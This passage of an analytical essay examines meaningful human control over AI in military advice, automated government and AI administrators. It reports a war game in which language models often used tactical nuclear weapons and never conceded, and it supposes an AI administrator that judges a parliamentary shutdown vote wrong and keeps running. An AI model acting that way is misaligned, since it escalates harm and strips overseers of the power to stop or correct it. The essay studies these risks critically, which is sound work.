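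The evidence for this scenario is disputed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later Washington Post reporting and consider the claim that operators had only seconds to decide probably incorrect. On their account, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, giving reviewers more time would not have solved the problem, because commanders above them had chosen the standard.

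For both scenarios, Amoroso and colleagues adapt a requirement that the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed for autonomous weapons. Decision-makers must be able to check whether what the system reports is true, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, estimate the effects of acting on them, and filter what it tells them. To achieve this, they propose three measures:

- Designers should build systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, warn them when they may be relying on the machine too much, and present results in a form they can interpret.
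- Armed forces should define who is responsible for what along the whole chain of command, from design to use.
- Training should correct exaggerated beliefs about AI and teach "reflective skepticism" as well as procedures.

They would like a treaty to contain these measures and see national doctrines and military manuals as second best.

Defining responsibilities mainly serves tracing, while better design and training mainly serve tracking. Slowing people down suits the Gaza scenario, where someone chose to move quickly, but an interface can't give people more time when a missile is on its way. The proposal also deals with operational decisions, for which others have largely set the aims. A president with six months to form a strategy could check every claim and consider every recommendation, and still choose only among options that one system had generated. For strategy, the requirement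 should also include giving leaders some source of facts and options outside the system.

### Does the system extend a commander's will or replace it?

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a weapon may be under meaningful human control even if nobody can recall it, and that a system that only gives advice may undermine that control. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out a person's decisions, from "will-offloading" systems, to which a person delegates decisions.

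Suppose a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. Her autonomous weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. She knows this, so she keeps it away from building sites, sends it at night, limits its range and chooses which sensors must agree before it fires. On Wood's view, the weapon then extends her will, even though nobody supervises it after launch. Even if it hits a bulldozer, she has been in control, as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling every fragment. On this view, people need to control the "policy loop", in which they set the rules, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them.

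Wood also rejects the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to weapons. He imagines a smart thermostat that cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, even though a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is about to visit. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason, but Wood thinks he still controls it and has forgotten his colleague's needs. This is a good objection to requiring a device to track moral reasons by itself, but a weaker one to the 2018 account, which applies tracking to the whole sociotechnical system. Wood and his thermostat together could have responded to the colleague's condition, because he could have changed the setting.

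Wood is more worried about decision-support systems, which he calls an archetypal form of will-offloading. The machine's recommendation comes first and frames everything people consider afterwards. If they trust it more than themselves, they begin to defer to it. A soldier who simply defers no longer makes a meaningful moral choice, even if she authorises every strike. Wood accepts that design and training can prevent this.

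Wood argues that setting the parameters of a targeting adviser differs in kind from setting those of a weapon, though the two might seem much the same. A weapon's user has to think through the whole engagement before launch, whereas an adviser's user gets involved only after the machine has made its recommendation.

People often use the two kinds of system this way, but they don't have to. A commander who accepts her weapon's factory settings without thinking has offloaded her will. A president can use an AI system to extend her will if she writes down her aims and a preliminary plan before asking it to find the weaknesses. The order of these steps matters, and a government can easily control it. The Dutch guidance on human review suggests a similar order for some cases.

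Wood's distinction between extending and replacing a leader's will fits strategy less well because it assumes that the leader already has a will to extend. A president may consult an AI system, as she would an adviser, because she has not yet made up her mind. The system then helps to form her will rather than extending or replacing it. Whether that will is her own depends on the two tests for ordinary advice.

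### How often do people follow bad advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task, which was to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

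Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from AI, they did so at an estimated rate of 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI before they understand its limits. But changing an answer does not necessarily indicate automation bias, since the suggestion was often right.

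In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of following its advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others. However, the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected it in about 45% of the trials analysed, perhaps because they were confident in their own answers.

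Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but the study cannot prove it. The comparison group took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common. The cadets had also identified more aircraft correctly during practice (77% against 52%), although the estimates adjust for this.

The results are harder to apply to strategy. Kahn and colleagues could count mistakes because each aircraft was either friendly or hostile. In the harder rounds, an important feature could be completely hidden, so participants had no way to check the advice. They excluded those rounds when they measured automation bias. Strategic advice resembles the excluded rounds, because a president cannot check a forecast of what a rival will do next year by looking more closely.

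### A war game without concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied what language models choose in a crisis. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

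At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because random accidents in the simulation escalated its choice.

Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline.

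These figures do not predict how an AI adviser would behave in a real crisis. The models acted as leaders, no humans played the same games for comparison, and the instructions gave one side a risk-tolerant leader. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from the rest of the scenario. Labs have since released stronger models.

Still, the missing concessions show a danger that could not have appeared in the aircraft experiments. If an adviser never lists a concession, a president who chooses only from its list cannot make one. She might reject its first recommendation, and so show no sign of automation bias, but her reasons for compromise would have no effect on the outcome. The deadline result matters for tracing because a president who had seen GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would probably think it cautious, and would not understand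 the system well enough to take responsibility for relying on it in a crisis.

### What states have promised

States broadly agree that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons but, according to Su and colleagues, have not defined which actions this covers. A working paper for the tenth review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. "Executing" clearly covers a launch, but "informing" could cover analyzing warnings, forecasting an enemy's response and drafting options, which is most of what an AI adviser would do.

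In India, only a political council can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, while an executive council provides information for its decision. A promise of human control that covered only authorisation would still allow the executive council to get all of that information from an AI system. India has not stated a clear official position on AI in nuclear forces.

Some general commitments on military AI do cover advice from AI. Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that asks states to train the personnel who use or approve military AI. The training should help them understand a system's limitations and reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and the word "personnel" suggests officers and operators more than presidents.

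In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

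According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had already called for AI "under human control" at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Voice of America found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the Shenzhen talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

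Bessent's version concerns who makes the final decision. If an AI system supplied the warning, the forecast and the war plan, and a president then ordered the attack, she would have kept the promise, because a human was involved and the system did not act autonomously. But involvement does not guarantee control, since the man who presses a button whenever a light goes on is also involved. China's wording is broad enough to include advice, but it commits China to very little because it does not define control.

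A promise that covered AI advice would have to specify what leaders receive before they decide. States could agree, for example, that no leader will order a nuclear strike before receiving at least one assessment that people prepared from the original sensor data without AI. Rivals could hardly verify compliance, because leaders are briefed in private. But each government has its own reason to adopt such a rule, since a false warning from its software could draw it into a nuclear war.

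## Can a government run largely by AI be under human control?

Suppose a state uses AI to pay benefits, collect taxes, draft laws, direct the police and advise its president. Even if each system tracks the right reasons and has a person responsible for it, the people might not control the state. Whether they do depends on what meaningful human control is for.

Abbink and colleagues find two ideals in meaningful human control. The moral ideal is that individuals keep control and responsibility within complex technical systems. The political ideal is that society keeps some control over how technology develops, which opposes technological determinism, the doctrine that technology is the main force shaping social life. They illustrate the doctrine with Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists.

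Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed tracking and tracing mainly for the moral ideal, and a state can achieve either ideal without the other. If a general seizes power and personally directs a fleet of armed drones, it is clear who is responsible, but society has no control. Conversely, nobody could answer for a wrong tax bill under a tax system that nobody understands, even if voters had approved the system in a referendum.

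### The reasons of a public that disagrees

Even if every voter has clear priorities, the majority may not. Suppose a state has money to spare, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Housing | Hospitals | Tax cut |
| Group B | Hospitals | Tax cut | Housing |
| Group C | Tax cut | Housing | Hospitals |

Two thirds of voters could prefer housing to hospitals while two thirds prefer hospitals to a tax cut and two thirds prefer a tax cut to housing. Whichever option an AI treasury chose, two thirds of voters would prefer one of the others. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. It differs from reasons underdetermination because every voter has a definite favourite. More data about what people want would not help, since the treasury would already know all their preferences.

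Parliaments get around the problem with procedures. They settle which proposals come to a vote and in what order, and the result binds everyone until they vote again. A different order might have produced a different law, but people can know the rules in advance and change them. An AI administration should therefore track the public's reasons as they emerge from elections, laws and courts, and not its own estimate of what everybody wants. That gives testers something to work with:

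| What changes | What the administration should change | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament raises a benefit | Every payment the new law covers | Payments under other laws |
| Voters elect a new government | Priorities that the law leaves to ministers | Rights set by statute, until parliament amends it |
| A court finds a practice unlawful | All cases of the same kind, not only the claimant's | Practices unaffected by the ruling |
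| Opinion polls shift | Nothing, until ministers or parliament act | Everything |

The last row is disputable, because a state that adjusted its policies to every poll would in one sense be more responsive. But no representative would have argued for the changes or taken responsibility for them, and anyone who could sway the polls could set policy.

Parliament never considers some reasons because nobody notices there is a political choice to make. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that governments can make significant political decisions through technical choices that look harmless. If a child protection model scores some types of family as risky, its designers have in effect decided what a good family is, without a vote. An AI administration would involve thousands of such choices. If the same AI also drafted bills and informed voters, it could shape the reasons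 it was supposed to track, just as an AI adviser can shape a president's reasons.

### One minister and fifty million decisions

The tracing condition requires at least one human who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. This is a weak requirement for a whole administration. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes 50 million decisions a year for one ministry and gets 99.9% of them right. It would still get 50,000 wrong. A minister who spent one minute reviewing each decision would need more than 400 years of full-time work to get through one year's decisions.

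A minister can still answer for the policy. She can know its rules, error rates and test results, and have the power to change it. Ministers have long answered in this way for departments whose files they never read. But a human ministry has thousands of officials between the minister and the citizen, each of whom understands part of the work and can object to it. If software replaces them, the minister alone may satisfy the wording of the tracing condition, although far fewer people are left to notice an injustice.

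Abbink and colleagues point out that the law needs an independent standard for who is really in control, so a constitution cannot put a government run largely by AI under human control by declaring the minister responsible for everything. The rule that no one should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, suggests dividing the administration until each part has a head who can realistically understand how it fails. No formula gives the right size for these parts, but a parliamentary committee could get a rough idea by asking each head, without notice, where the system goes wrong most often, who suffers from it and whether the head could suspend it that day.

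Someone also has to answer for the combined effect of an AI system's decisions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons observes that the fault may lie there rather than in any single decision that a citizen could appeal. For example, if software sends slightly too many inspectors to poor districts, each visit may still be defensible.

The 2018 account has a further gap when applied to a state. It requires a person to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible, but it does not require that anyone have the power to do so. A carmaker faces courts and regulators that it does not control, whereas a head of state may control both.

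### Do systems that track add up to a state that tracks?

A citizen's case often passes through many hands. Suppose an application for support goes through 20 linked steps, from checking the applicant's identity to sending the money, and each step tracks the relevant reasons in 95% of cases. These numbers are invented too. If failures at different steps are independent, all 20 steps track in only about 36% of cases:

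0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For the whole chain to reach 95%, each step would need about 99.7%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps fail independently. If all 20 steps failed on exactly the same cases, perhaps because they shared a model that made mistakes about one kind of family, the chain would track in 95% of cases. If no two steps failed on the same case, every case would contain a failure, since 20 × 5% = 100%. The true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Offices that share a model would probably be nearer the top of this range. Their overall success rate would be higher, but every step would fail for the same families, and later steps would be unlikely to catch earlier mistakes. Steps that work differently can correct one another. If they caught and repaired half of all failures, the figure for independent failures would rise from 36% to about 60%.

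Perfecting each step is not enough either. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, which examines how people could lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that institutions can drift away from human interests even when every AI system in them follows its local instructions. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025), in *Self-governing systems*, give a small example from a data centre, where one software agent turns processors on to increase throughput while another turns them off to save energy.

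In a state, such combinations can ruin people. Suppose the tax office takes an overdue payment from a mother's account, so she misses her rent. The landlord evicts her, the housing office puts her behind applicants without arrears, and child protection software correctly reports that her children have no stable home. Each office has followed its own statute. Parliament never intended a woman to lose her children over a late tax payment, but no office had the job of preventing it.

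To find such failures, testers have to change one fact and follow its effects through every office. They can't test every combination, because 20 offices form 190 pairs that might interact badly, and larger groups add more. They could start with the outcomes that matter most, such as losing a home or a child, and work backwards. Somebody also has to be responsible for the connections between offices, with the authority to make one office wait for another.

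### A ruler whose AI carries out only his wishes

All these systems could work together perfectly but serve only one man. Pitt and colleagues recall that Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in the 1950s that a person or group might use machines of government to increase their control over everyone else.

Until now, rulers have needed human staff. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need people to work in their security forces. These people can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI officials, if the ruler can control them, form no power base of their own. Human staff have been an unreliable check, and many have taken part in mass murder, but a regime that depended on them needed a great many people to cooperate every day.

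The tracing condition does not rule out such a state, because it requires only "at least one human". If the ruler understands his administration and knows that others may rightly blame him, everything it does traces back to him, perhaps more clearly than in a democracy with a divided coalition. Even if he did not foresee all its effects, responsibility would probably trace to his decision to govern this way, as with the drunk driver.

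Whether the state meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons are relevant. If only the ruler's reasons count, the state meets it, as the weapon in the unlawful attack did. If the relevant reasons are those that come from elections, laws and courts, it fails badly, because a lost election or an adverse ruling would change nothing unless the ruler wanted it to. The second standard is better for a state. A private car may reasonably serve its owner's wishes within the law, but a government exercises power over people who have not agreed to be subject to one man's wishes.

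An AI administration that followed the law rather than the ruler would restore part of the old check on his power, but only while he could not retrain it. Whoever can change the instructions of an AI administration can change overnight what every office does, which no ruler could do with a human civil service. A constitution could therefore require several bodies, such as parliament and a court, to consent to any change to those instructions.

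### A state that nobody rules

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a state could slip out of human control without anyone seizing it. In their view, states serve people partly because citizens can vote and protest, but perhaps even more because states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers, for example, encouraged states to provide schooling and extend political rights. By contrast, states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be more independent of them. AI could weaken the state's need for people in several ways:

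- AI does most of the work, so tax revenue comes from its profits instead of people's wages.
- AI takes over much of policing and defence, so the government needs fewer people's loyalty and may be able to stop protests before they start.
- AI drafts and interprets laws, which may become too complex for people to understand without its help.

A government could come to be run largely by AI without anyone planning it, because a state that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals, and automating each office may save money. In a mild version, crime falls, services improve and elections continue. Politicians still formally decide, but they increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In an extreme version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as an inconvenience.

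In the milder version, tracking could look intact for years, because every system might pass its own tests and a new law would still change what the offices do. But if the state stopped responding to citizens, they could do little to make it start again, so its responsiveness would depend on how the systems happened to be set up. The 2018 account requires systems to respond demonstrably and verifiably, and people who need the state's own AI to understand the law could hardly verify that.

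Tracing fails more clearly. The state would still have ministers, but they might understand little of what they signed. Many people would have brought this about, each for a decent reason, such as a deadline or a budget. One could try to trace the outcome back to them, as with the drunk driver, and published warnings make it harder for them to plead ignorance. But unlike the drunk driver, each could truthfully reply that automating one more office made hardly any difference.

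Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario is unlikely to unfold this way. He objects that its feedback loops only reinforce the drift, and that it assumes society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what happens, which is why a sound bank can fail if its customers believe it will. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could set off mass movements and serious conflict well before AI could replace a civil service. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

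Kulveit and colleagues argue that opposition may fail because companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's objection gives strong reason to doubt that the drift would go unopposed, but it does not refute the mechanism. Resistance also works best early, since a strike by tax officials has an effect only while the state still needs them.

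Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs people to run its offices and police its streets, so its example does not show whether those institutions would survive if the state also depended less on its citizens' work.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. A government could publish the same figure for its own decisions. The figure would not measure how good the decisions were, but a steep rise would give voters a reason to ask who still understood those decisions.

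### Proposals for democratic control

Bogiatzis-Gibbons distinguishes "weak" and "strong" democratic control. Weak control covers only the state's own use of AI. The government must disclose its systems, for example in a public register like those of Helsinki and Amsterdam. It must use them under valid laws that voters can influence through fair elections. An authority independent of the executive must also supervise the systems. He draws on the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen for this idea, who wanted a separate "control" branch of government.

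Strong control also covers private AI, and lets the public decide whether a field such as child protection should use AI at all. Citizens' assemblies could take part in such decisions. The timing of these decisions matters because withdrawing a system does not necessarily undo its effects. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social workers had already lost skills to automation and did not regain them.

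An independent control branch would help with both conditions. It could run tests that span several offices, which no single office has a reason to run, and the people in charge would have to answer to somebody they could not dismiss. Assemblies could help establish the public's reasons on questions parliament has never discussed.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers three objections:

- Democratic control might stifle innovation. He replies that the public need not guide every technical decision, and that states have managed to balance technological progress with other aims before.
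- New bodies might weaken parliaments and courts, or lack the necessary knowledge. He would give them a basis in statute, limited tasks and expert advice, with competing experts so that no one group captures them.
- The state might overstep its legitimate power. Robert Nozick, whose theory of knowledge inspired the tracking condition, also thought that the state should do little beyond protecting property and similar rights. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that AI systems often rest on shared work, open-source code and public subsidies, so their owners cannot claim an absolute right to them.

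The objection about cost is harder to answer. He accepts that a state may use thousands of algorithms and cannot hold an assembly on each, so whoever chooses which ones get an assembly has considerable power.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an authority, such as a company or a government, has given up to a democratic process:

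| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, when the authority asks and on questions it chooses |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under fixed rules |
| 3 | Makes decisions that the authority cannot veto |
| 4 | Also begins automatically when a set condition is met |
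| 5 | Also governs when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the highest level everywhere, because a binding process commits the authority to a bad decision if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. The scale measures only the transfer of power, so they assess the quality of the process separately.

A ruler could stay at level 1 indefinitely, choosing the questions and ignoring the answers. Level 3 would bind him in theory, but in practice only if his AI administration obeyed the assembly's decision when he told it not to. In the state that nobody rules, even level 5 might achieve little if the participants got all their information about the issues from the government's AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving individuals more power over the state also exposes it more to changes in culture, which AI may also be driving. This is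 a reason to give assemblies sources of information that the government does not run, not to give them less power.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has a "virtual minister" for artificial intelligence, a program called Diella. Two presidential decrees of September 2025 appointed the prime minister and his cabinet and included provisions on Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul these provisions, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law.

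On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority, so the decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). It did so largely because it found it had no power to review the provisions on the grounds the members had chosen. But it also stated the principle that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

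The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court held that Diella is a program without legal capacity, used as a tool for processing data in public procurement, and is neither a minister nor a ministry. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it, and the provisions have legal effect only for the prime minister. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

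People, then, still have the legal power to decide, and much of Diella's intended work is still planned. In a speech published on a 2026 government page, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that the state was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of cost limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the page, humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

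The promise may mean little for the official who awards a contract. If Diella helps to specify what the state buys, sets the maximum price and assesses the offers, the official, like van den Hoven's narrowly embedded official, may have no independent grounds for disagreeing with it. The government could check tracking with the two tests from the permit example, changing first a bid's price and then the name of the company's owner.

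Rama instead cites an overall fall in the share of procedures without competition, from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. That is a real improvement if the figures are right, but they cannot show whether somebody wrote a specification to fit one company.

The ruling clarifies who holds legal power, but not who understands the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. The prime minister cannot follow every tender, so the purchasing body would need named officials who know Diella's weaknesses and can overrule it.

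Critics suspect the people behind Diella more than the program itself. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a local account of a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. The investigation does not prove guilt, but officials who wanted to favour certain companies could do so through Diella's instructions and present the result as the work of an impartial machine. An independent supervisor would therefore need access to the contracts, Diella's instructions and a record of who changed those instructions.

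## Is tracking enough, or must people also be able to stop the system?

An independent supervisor could read all of an AI system's instructions and publish its mistakes, yet have no way to switch it off. As worded, the tracking and tracing conditions do not require anyone to be able to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the two conditions necessary, which does not imply that meeting both is enough.

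They sometimes argue as though meeting both conditions were enough for meaningful human control. They use the weapon in the unlawful attack to show that a system can be under such control and still do wrong, and their evidence that it is under control is that it meets both conditions. That argument works only if the two conditions together are enough. Later writers also tend to present the pair as a complete list. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* names tracking and tracing as the two main conditions a system must satisfy, and Kozlovski treats them as what designers must meet "in order to achieve" control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are more careful and allow that a system with all four of their properties may still fall short of meaningful human control.

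### An administrator that nobody can stop

Suppose a country leaves its benefits, taxes and permits to a single AI administrator. The system perfectly follows the public's reasons, as they emerge from elections, laws and courts. When parliament raises a benefit, the higher payments go out the next morning. A commissioner understands what the system can do and accepts that people may hold her responsible for it. But nobody can shut it down or replace it, because no official can disconnect its computers and the last people who knew how to do the work without it have retired.

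Read literally, both conditions hold. There is still a good case that people do not control this administrator.

Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and values. That problem concerns what a system does, not who could make it do something else. The paper on automated driving openly accepts this, saying that engineers traditionally look for control in the causal link between a controller and a machine, whereas meaningful human control is mainly a matter of whether the machine's behaviour would vary with the controller's reasons. But a detective who follows a woman through a city also varies his behaviour with hers. He turns left when she does, and would have turned right if she had. Few people would say that she controls him, since she cannot make him stop.

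Other definitions start from what the controller can do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, borrow one from research on company boards, in which control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They distinguish it from oversight, which means reviewing what a system has done or setting policy for it. Appeals, liability rules and accident reports are all oversight. A parliamentary vote to withdraw a system is also oversight on their definition, and it prevents harm only if someone has the operational control needed to carry it out. People living under the unstoppable administrator still have plenty of oversight, because courts can hear complaints and the commissioner can publish statistics, but neither can stop the administrator.

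Participants in the weapons debate have often listed intervention as a separate requirement. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped to shape the concept, wanted an opportunity for timely human intervention as well as mechanisms for accountability. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) finds the same requirement in existing definitions, under which a supervisor must be able to change the system's settings, deactivate it or stop it from engaging a target, and must have enough time to do so.

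### The kind master

Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom gives a political reason for wanting this power. On this view, people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never beat him or even give him an order, but the slave is still unfree because everything he enjoys depends on the master staying kind.

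*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) discusses how Robert Sparrow, the critic of autonomous weapons, applied this idea to a superintelligent AI that is friendly to people. Sparrow argues that such an AI would treat people as they treat their pets, and even a well-treated pet has no say in whether its owner keeps treating it well.

Luck doubts that being dominated by such an AI would be so bad. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, an article about his work, he explains that if it were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided the AI was the right kind of agent. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere "for the right reasons". Koutsakis and Giannakaki's *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (2024) calls this approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't.

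Luck's argument holds only if the AI is the right kind of agent and remains so. If people misjudged the AI or it changed, they would have no remedy. The administrator is far less powerful than a superintelligence, but the citizens it governs have the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Would it stop if people had reason to stop it?

The best reply is that the example contradicts itself. If a system tracks the public's reasons, it also tracks their reasons for getting rid of it. In the notation used for tracking, with R(stop) meaning that those reasons favour a shutdown:

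- If the public's reasons favoured stopping the administrator, it would stop: R(stop) □→ stop

An administrator that kept running after parliament had lawfully voted to close it would fail this test. So "nobody can stop it" needs to be made more precise:

| Administrator | Parliament votes to close it | A fault makes it ignore that vote |
|---|---|---|
| Defiant | It keeps running | It keeps running |
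| Compliant | It shuts itself down | It keeps running |
| Replaceable | It shuts itself down | Officials disconnect it and take over the work |

The reply resolves the case of the defiant administrator, which tracks the public's reasons poorly. The compliant administrator remains a problem because it meets the tracking condition even though people have no independent means of stopping it.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit held that state power does not dominate people if it is forced to track their interests and ideas. The compliant administrator does not meet this condition, because it tracks those interests and ideas without being forced to.

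One could object that parliaments have always depended on others to carry out their decisions. A vote to close a ministry takes effect only because civil servants and police go along with it. But those are many separate people, and a government can replace the ones who refuse, whereas the administrator is a single system without a substitute.

### Disposition or power?

The tracking condition concerns a disposition, an idea that comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control. They distinguish guidance control from regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise. In their example, Sally is driving a car with dual controls and steers to the right. Her instructor lets her, but if she had tried to go left, he would have turned the car right anyway. Sally could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she still guided it to the right and is responsible for doing so.

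Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires only guidance control. This may well be correct for a theory of blame, but it is much less plausible for a public that wants to govern itself, because governing consists largely of choosing between alternatives. The 2018 account adopted their concept of control, which they designed to work without the power to choose between alternatives, and this is why neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires that power.

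A disposition can also disappear, for instance after a software update. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a fault stops the administrator from responding to parliament. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such fault is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). If officials have a separate off switch that works 95% of the time, the chance of at least one fault they cannot end is about 1.5% (1 − 0.9995³⁰). The inputs are invented, and the results hold only if officials restore an equally reliable system each time and the cause of a fault does not also disable the switch.

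Even without a fault, the compliant administrator might keep running when people want to stop it, depending on which reasons it tracks. Suppose voters want to run their own offices again, though the results would be somewhat worse. If the system tracks what parliament decides, it shuts down. If it tracks normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp proposes, it has to weigh self-government against the harm of more mistakes. It may conclude that the vote was wrong, so whether people can stop using the system would depend on the system's own judgement.

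Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a better answer available, because they apply tracking to the whole sociotechnical system. If that system includes parliament and its officials as well as the software, it should respond to a reason to stop even when the software does not. The compliant administrator fails this stricter test, and giving officials a way to disconnect it would help the system pass. On this reading, how the whole system would respond depends on what the people in it can do. Strictly speaking, though, a person need not do the disconnecting. A second AI that disconnected the first on parliament's orders would do just as well, as long as it did not develop a fault too.

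Tracing involves human power more directly, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to ensure that somebody is able and willing to prevent harm. Kozlovski likewise reads it as requiring the system to make it technologically feasible for the responsible person to act on that responsibility. If the only way to prevent some harm is to switch the administrator off, the commissioner cannot prevent it. It is also doubtful that others may rightly blame her for a harm she could not prevent. Blame might trace back to the people who installed the system, as a drunk driver's blame traces back to the decision to drink, but the administrator will still be running in fifty years, when those people are dead.

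So tracing, as originally explained, probably does rule out the unstoppable administrator. But the requirement that excludes it appears only in the explanation. The two clauses that define the condition mention only what a person understands, and the definition should include the requirement too. Tracing also needs only one capable person, so a ruler who kept the only switch in his own office would satisfy it. From a republican point of view, the citizens would still have a master, now the ruler instead of the administrator.

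### What a power to stop would involve

People can sometimes control something without being able to stop it. Wood is right that a soldier who throws a grenade may still be in control, even though nobody can recall it. But the grenade's effects are over in seconds, and the soldier decided to throw it. An administrator keeps running indefinitely and governs people who were never asked whether to start it.

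Unlike stopping a weapon, which usually prevents harm, stopping a benefits system leaves people without money for rent. A usable power to stop an office's system therefore has to include a way to keep the service running, such as repeating last month's payments while officials review the new ones, or going back to an earlier version of the system. It also requires staff who can still do the work, and they become harder to provide as institutions grow dependent on AI.

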